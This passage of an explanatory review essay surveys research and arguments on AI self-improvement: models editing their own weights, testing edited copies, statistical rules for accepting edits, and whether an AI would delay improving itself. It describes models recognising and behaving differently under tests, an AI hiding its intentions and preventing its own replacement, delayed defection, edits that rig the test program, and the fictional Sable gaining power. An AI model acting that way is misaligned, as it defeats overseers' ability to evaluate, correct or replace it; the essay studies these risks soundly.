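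The choice of weights was no more deliberate, because the model had apparently started reading at the top of the list. When the list showed the network's layers in order, 62 per cent of the valid edits were in the first layer, but the share fell to 2.9 per cent when Ling and colleagues shuffled the list.

The gains depended largely on the program that tested the edits, which kept about 4 per cent of the 11,580 proposals. The highest scores come from the best of many runs. Runs that Ling and colleagues had picked in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. They also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. With the shuffled list, the best random result on GSM8K was 32.8 per cent, compared with 31.9 for the model's own edits. On MATH-500, the model reached 17.3 per cent, while random search with the same number of attempts found no improvement.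 Nobody tried random search under the conditions that led to 61.0 per cent, so it is unknown how close it would have come to that score.

Ling and colleagues also tried 352 random edits individually for each of the two tests. Most had no measurable effect or caused harm, but the best edit for GSM8K scored 22.3 per cent on that test, and a different edit scored 14.0 per cent on MATH-500. GPT-6 had found two edits for the same model, and the simpler one scored slightly lower than these, at 22.0 and 13.8 per cent, so its scores are no evidence that GPT-6 understood the network. GPT-6's other edit, which removed the direction linked to repetition, is much stronger evidence. It scored 66.9 and 49.5 per cent, and the random program could not have produced it, because the edit depends on measured activations.

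The loop did not make the model a better editor. In a variant where the original model proposed every edit and only the copy that answered questions changed, average results were about the same. Some of the best models kept improving over further rounds, but typical ones stalled.

### A larger model that edits itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave more control to a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. It wrote its own Python code to analyse and change its weights, but could not use gradients. It could make 20 requests to run itself, each to either test an edit on many practice problems or record its activations. The edits changed a separate copy, so a bad edit could not damage the model's reasoning during a session.

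In one session, the model found that 80.5 per cent of its answers had run out of tokens, but 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It then compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. They differed most in the late layers, so it weakened the difference there, but this made results worse in most of its tests. Finally, it removed 5 per cent of a similar direction at layer 8, which raised its score on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. The diagnosis was sensible, but the model could not predict that the obvious edit would fail.

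Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check. Before submitting an edit, the model learned how it had performed on 256 reserved practice problems. It ended five sessions without submitting anything. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from the edits it submitted.

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one kind of weight by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
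| 2 | Reverse and quadruple the last layer's output along one direction | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Raise the same kind of weight as in session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be chance. But the worst and best of the three edits had the same result on the reserved problems, perhaps because answers there had a shorter token limit. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. This is weak evidence about repeated self-improvement, because every session started from the original weights and no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

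According to the model's explanation, the edit in session 8 makes certain layers forget earlier text faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens did fall, from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, many of the best edits also changed how fast a layer forgets, and the small model had no explanation for why they worked. The larger model's explanation is plausible, but a higher score does not confirm it. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with random edits, and a random search over simple changes might have found this edit too.

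A second experiment gives better evidence of understanding. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of weights in a copy of the model with strong random noise, and the copy then solved no problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. For each of many grids of weights, the model compared the largest weight with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged grid, in layer 30, and no more than about 162 in any other. The model limited the extreme values in that grid and, unnecessarily, in 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0 per cent of new problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. It also regained 83 per cent of the original accuracy on questions about images, although the model had tested its repair only on text.

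The model correctly located a cause, but it misjudged the rest of its edit. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to layer 30, the copy solved 55.0 per cent. The damage was also easy to spot. Noise less than a third as strong barely changed the model's accuracy, so the experiment had to use values extreme enough for a short program to find. A bad habit learned in training would not stand out in this way.

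### Whether self-editing requires a large model

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, because three smaller models from the same family failed:

- The 2B model made no edit. Nine tenths of its code did not run, and it described itself as having no weights that it could change.
- The 4B model's edits left it unable to solve a single problem in any of 17 tests. It kept adding more and withdrew them only at the end.
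- The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its score from 47.5 per cent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss.

This seems to contradict Ling and colleagues, whose 0.8B model improved itself dramatically. The results differ mainly because Ling and colleagues' program made sure that edits had a valid format, tested each one and threw out the failures, whereas the model in Fan and colleagues' study had to do nearly all of this itself. Fan and colleagues similarly conclude that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". The 0.8B model also had more to gain, since it failed to finish about 90 per cent of its answers. Some of the pattern in Fan and colleagues' study may be chance, because every size except the 27B model had only one complete session on its own weights.

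Larger models therefore seem to be better at testing edits and rejecting bad ones. The evidence that they are better at predicting what an edit will do is much weaker. None of these studies reports asking an editor to forecast how a list of edits would affect answers to new questions and then scoring the forecasts, which would test prediction more directly than mathematics scores do.

### How far the results extend to stronger systems

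The scores in *WeightBench* suggest that more capable models will not improve evenly across tasks. From the smallest Claude model to the largest, the score for writing networks more than doubled, while the score for recognising infeasible edits stayed at the level of guessing. A superintelligent system might still learn to recognise them, since these experiments don't prove that it's impossible, and all the editors could run the network only a small number of times, often 20 or 50. But the rapid progress in writing small networks does not show that models will become able to foresee the results of edits to large trained ones.

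In most of these studies, the editor was also far more capable than the network it edited. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, candidate edits raised the 0.8B model's score on held-out questions by an average of 12.7 points, and the 9B model's by 0.7. The larger model had fewer obvious faults to repair, and the tests left it less room to improve. A system that edits itself is no more capable than its target, however intelligent it becomes. If it is already very capable, it may also have few faults as simple as getting stuck in a loop.

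A network with a trillion weights is also 58 million times as large as the one that GPT-6 recognised as playing Breakout. Reading that many weights as text takes a large fraction of the computation used for training, so a system would have to use programs to search them, as Qwen3.5-27B did when it looked for the damage. Those programs find only what their author thinks to look for, though a more intelligent author would probably think of more.

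Predicting an edit's effect also becomes more valuable as the gains from single edits get smaller, because small gains are hard to measure. With 490 problems and eight answers to each, Fan and colleagues could measure an edit's effect to within about 1.5 points. Measuring it to within a tenth of a point in the same way would have required about 110,000 problems for every edit.

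## Improving oneself without full self-understanding

An agent can improve something without knowing how it works. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. In the Self-WSP experiments, a small model greatly raised its own mathematics score while giving nonsensical reasons for its edits. In both cases, improvement came from trying many variants and keeping the ones that worked. A superintelligent system could do the same with its weights, or look for improvements that don't change them. It would still have to make some predictions, but these would often be easier than predicting the effect of a given edit.

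### Testing an edited copy

The most direct method is for the system to edit a frozen copy of itself, run the copy in a sandbox (a closed environment where its actions have no outside effects), and adopt the edit only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the edited copy completes a million independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. If people use the system a billion times a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day.

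The table shows how this limit falls with more trials. The last column assumes trials of a thousand tokens each, using the same dense trillion-weight network and data centre as the earlier estimates.

| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 20 seconds |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 | 33 minutes |
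| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 17 hours |

A system with that much hardware can run many tests. But a person or program must decide whether each of the three billion results is a failure, and a checker that overlooks one kind of failure will probably overlook it every time. The trials must also be independent. If a program generates a million trials from 1,000 templates, and trials from the same template tend to pass or fail together, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

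The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure does. A system can survive 3,000 wrong answers to arithmetic questions, but it might not survive a single failure that deletes its only backup.

Some methods measure more than whether each trial failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast rare behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reviews other recent methods, which use a model's activations to guide the estimate. A system could use such methods on its own copies, but the forecasts by Jones and colleagues concern behaviours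 that somebody has already thought to look for.

### Situations and goals that tests miss

All these numbers hold only if the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the tests. Suppose the edited network always fails in a situation that occurs in one in ten million test trials. A million trials have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If that situation later occurs in one in a hundred uses, the network will fail ten million times a day. Self-improvement makes such shifts more likely, since a more capable system will probably be given harder tasks and more powerful tools than its predecessor.

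The edited copy may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence that current models often recognise tests. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned being evaluated in about 1 per cent of transcripts, but its activations showed signs of this awareness in 29 per cent. Suppressing the representation of this awareness modestly increased misbehaviour. The problem may be worse for an agent that tests itself, because the edited copy has nearly the same knowledge as the agent that designed the test. The agent could suppress the copy's awareness too, but it would first have to find the right representation, which requires some self-transparency.

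Changed goals are especially hard to detect because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Salib cites an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Tests with more chests than keys could hardly have revealed this, however many the researchers ran.

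Some goals would affect behavior only after a long time. In its first hour, an agent that will cooperate for a year and then stop may behave exactly like one that will always cooperate. A million one-hour trials add up to 114 years of operation, but none of them shows what happens in the second hour. A simulation could make a year pass more quickly, as long as the copy being tested cannot tell it from the real world.

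### A statistical rule for accepting edits

A system that tests many edits will sooner or later adopt a bad one that scored well by chance. The Gödel machine avoids this by demanding a proof before each change. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a test on fresh data:

1. The system proposes a change and tries it on practice questions.
2. It freezes the changed version, the current version and the scoring rule.
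3. It sets the largest acceptable probability of adopting this change if it is not an improvement. For the kth test, this can be δ/(k(k+1)), where δ is the limit for all tests together.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh questions and adopts the new one only if the evidence meets that standard.

With δ at 5 per cent, the first test may have an error probability of at most 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the third 0.42 per cent. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many tests follow. If each test is valid, the chance that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5 per cent.

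The tests require many questions. Under a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 236,000 questions give the first test a 90 per cent chance of accepting a true gain of one percentage point. For the hundredth test, about 500,000 are enough. A gain of a tenth of a point requires a hundred times as many.

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a numerical integration program, which approximated areas under curves and could change one of its own settings. When the program adopted changes after checking only eight problems, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the full rule, no run did, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed a 5 per cent error in every test also made no mistakes and took less work, so the experiment does not show that the shrinking limits were necessary. In a second experiment,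 an image classifier passed the first test with a gain of 11.9 points. The rule rejected the next candidate, which had gained 0.43 points on practice images but lost 0.02 on fresh ones.

The guarantee covers only the average score on a fixed kind of question, so an edit that slightly improves a million answers but causes one disaster can pass. The system must also be unable to change the program that runs the test, since an edit to that program could make every later edit pass. This restriction is manageable because the program can be ordinary code, short enough to check line by line. Improvement may also eventually stop. If no single test can provide more than a fixed strength of evidence, the shrinking limits will eventually require stronger evidence than any test can provide, and the system will adopt only finitely many changes.

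### Backups and small steps

A backup of the weights makes an edit reversible, but only if the damage appears in time and whoever controls the backup still wants to restore it. An agent with changed goals would not want its old ones back, so the unedited version should keep control of the backup and run the edited version without giving it access to the backup. Even then, as Wu and colleagues point out, restoring old weights does not recover the resources spent or the opportunities missed in the meantime, or undo actions in the outside world.

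Lermen warns that human developers could lose the option of going back to an earlier model, because a misaligned system far more capable than they are might hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement. An agent that creates a much more capable version of itself faces the same risk.

Making small changes limits how much can go wrong at once, but the agent must still predict that a small change in the weights will cause only a small change in behaviour. That prediction can fail when a neuron crosses its threshold. Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each edit lowers some skill by a tenth of a percentage point, and the agent's tests can detect only a loss of a full point. If the agent compares each version only with the previous one, it will find nothing wrong, but a hundred edits will lower the skill by ten points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software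 in which a similar process is called "bio-creep".

Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one catches small changes that add up in skills that have a score, but it works less well for goals. If each version disagrees with the one before it on 1 per cent of choices, the fiftieth could disagree with the original on half of them. The original could judge those choices, but a much more capable version may have reasons that the original cannot follow, so a disagreement could mean either a changed goal or a better plan.

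### Improving everything except the weights

An agent could also write better software around its network, add tools such as a calculator or a database, or run on faster hardware. Software is easier to understand than weights because its parts have names and definite purposes. The agent still has to predict how its unchanged network will act with new information and abilities. The gain is limited because the same network must still decide what to do and judge the results. If calculation takes half of the agent's working time and a tool makes calculation instantaneous, the agent will work only twice as fast.

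Salib considers faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk form of self-improvement, but he thinks it could still change an agent's priorities. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would find the outside world extremely slow and face different trade-offs from the person it copied. Getting better hardware might also require large projects, such as building a chip factory, which people could notice and stop.

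An agent that runs more copies of itself may create competitors. Exact copies have the same goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy aims to bend the metal itself. Salib expects such self-referential goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Even copies with a shared goal may not achieve it together, just as a company can act against the aims of its employees.

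### Training a successor

An agent could train a new network instead of editing itself. It could do this without understanding any individual weight, but it would have to predict which goals the training would produce.

Training two AIs on the same objective does not guarantee that they will have the same goals. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. This AI trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It is an improvement by the shared objective, but the first AI wants metal bent, so it regards the successor as a failure. The first AI cannot just copy its own goal into the successor because it does not know how to find that goal in its weights.

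*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that an AI could build a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust, using the method that made the AI itself trustworthy. For example, it could train the successor to follow instructions on difficult tasks and rely on this behaviour carrying over to new ones. But even if the AI is right that it is trustworthy, it is only one success for the method. At 95 per cent confidence, one success rules out only methods that work less than one time in twenty. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish testing a trained network from testing the procedure that produced it, since the same procedure may give a different result next time. The AI could get better evidence by training thousands of small successors, but it would then have to predict whether the method works equally well for large ones.

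A successor's abilities are also easier to check than its goals. Lermen notes that research on AI capabilities has clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right, but nobody has a comparable measure of honesty or lack of interest in power. An agent that picked successors by their test scores would therefore select mainly for ability.

A specialised successor may be easier to control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable. According to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the book with a video version, Sable builds versions of itself that are smarter in narrow fields, such as biomedicine, but limited so that they follow orders. Such successors could help an agent solve particular problems, but they would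 not improve the agent's own general reasoning.

### Rebuilding in a comprehensible form

If an agent built the more comprehensible successor that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, it would have to take one uncertain step. After that, it could calculate the effects of further changes much more reliably.

Some parts of a network would be easy to rebuild. One line of code can replace the 226,000 weights of the network that adds modulo 113. A database can replace the weights that store the populations of towns. The database might take up as much space as the weights, but each entry would have a label, and the agent could change one without affecting the others. A design can therefore be large and still be comprehensible. Abilities for which nobody knows the rules would be harder to rebuild. Programmers spent decades writing rules for recognising objects in photographs, and trained networks then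 did much better. A superintelligent system might find better rules, or it might have to choose between a design that it understands and one that works well.

The agent would also have to move its goals into the new design, which requires knowing what they are. It could put a million choices to a frozen copy of itself and look for written rules that predict the answers. But several sets of rules may fit the same million answers and give different answers in new cases, as the goals of collecting keys and opening chests did. The agent could then understand its new goals perfectly without being sure they match its old ones.

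### Whether an uncertain agent would wait

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once AIs can change themselves freely, they will fix whatever they consider flaws by their current standards. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of new information.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that this happens immediately. In their story, the AI Sable tries to improve itself but finds that gradient descent would change its goals and that it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand, so it gains power by other means. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable does not rewrite itself until it completely understands its own thinking, which takes three years. It keeps its memories and preferences and quickly becomes superintelligent.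 Yudkowsky and Soares call the details speculative illustrations, so the story is not evidence that such a breakthrough is possible or would take three years.

Salib agrees about the danger and thinks it could deter AIs from improving themselves for a long time. His argument involves three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI might have different goals, and aligning the improved AI, meaning giving it the goals its creator wants. An AI that has the first two abilities but not the third has good reason to delay improving itself.

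Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger of improving AI first, then become able to do it, and only later solve alignment. Recognising the danger seems to be part of what an AI needs to know to improve AI deliberately, while alignment is harder because an AI with the right goals is only one of many capable AIs that could be built. People fit this pattern, since most can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and none has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs. He adds that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, humans would probably solve it soon as well.

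*If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about rapid self-improvement by a misaligned AI. If humans cannot reliably give an AI the goals they want, an AI at least as intelligent as a human would realise that it has the same problem with an improved version of itself. It would then refuse to make large improvements unless it could solve alignment.

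An agent considering a particular edit to itself needs enough confidence that the edit will preserve its goals, but it does not need a general solution to alignment. It may have that confidence about adding a calculator long before it has it about retraining its whole network. This difference is missing from both arguments, which treat alignment as a single problem that an agent has either solved or not.

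### Self-knowledge and tolerance for risk

How confident an agent must be that its goals will survive an improvement depends on what it stands to gain. Let s be its chance of achieving its goals if it stays as it is, t its chance if it improves and keeps its goals, and q the probability that its goals survive the improvement. If an improved version with different goals is worth nothing to the agent, improving gives it a chance qt of achieving its goals, so this is the better choice when q is greater than s/t. With s at 60 per cent and t at 90 per cent, q must be above two thirds. If a rival is about to overtake the agent and s falls to 18 per cent, any q above 20 per cent is enough.

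Self-transparency affects both q and how well the agent can estimate it. Several replies to the two arguments hold that q could be high even without full self-understanding. One commenter on the LessWrong essay replied that an AI already contains its own values, so it can improve unrelated parts of itself without locating those values exactly. Another commenter asked how the AI could know which parts are unrelated. The first commenter is probably right about separate tools, such as a calculator, because an agent can see what they do. The objection is stronger for weights, since emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's character.

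*Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine foom*, a discussion of the same question ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement), includes the reply that an AI could model itself, inspect itself and experiment on copies better than humans can. An AI does have one real advantage over human developers, because it can ask an unedited copy of itself to judge the edited version's choices, whereas developers have no program that contains human values. This tests the AI's goals well, but only for the choices it thinks to ask about.

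Other critics argue that simple goals are easier to preserve. An agent that wants only to maximise the number of paper clips could write its goal down in a sentence and check each successor against it. But this works only if the agent knows its goal. An AI that came to value bending metal while it was making paper clips might mistakenly write that its goal is to maximise the number of paper clips.

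Other replies concern the agent's willingness to take risks, and do not require it to understand its weights any better. One commenter on the LessWrong essay observed that an agent that accepted no risk would be unable to act. Others said that an AI might be overconfident or might value greater intelligence for its own sake. People also choose experiences that they expect to change their values, and often approve of the change afterwards. In the discussion of foom, a commenter pointed out that a successor with only some of the agent's goals may still be worth creating if it is much more powerful.

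As long as agents with unreliable goals can gain power by improving themselves, a cautious agent that waits to improve itself may lose everything it wants to protect. Human developers, rather than the AI, may also decide whether to proceed. Lermen cites OpenAI's aim of having a fully automated AI research system by 2028. If such a system improves its successors because it is told to, Salib's argument about what an AI would choose for itself may not apply.

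Salib replies that AIs might avoid an arms race more easily than humans. Only a few AIs may be able to improve themselves, and they could show one another their code to prove that they intend to keep an agreement. But he acknowledges that this works only if each AI can understand the relevant parts of the others' code. If an AI's intentions are in its weights, the other AIs would have to find them there, and they may be no better at reading those weights than the AI itself is.
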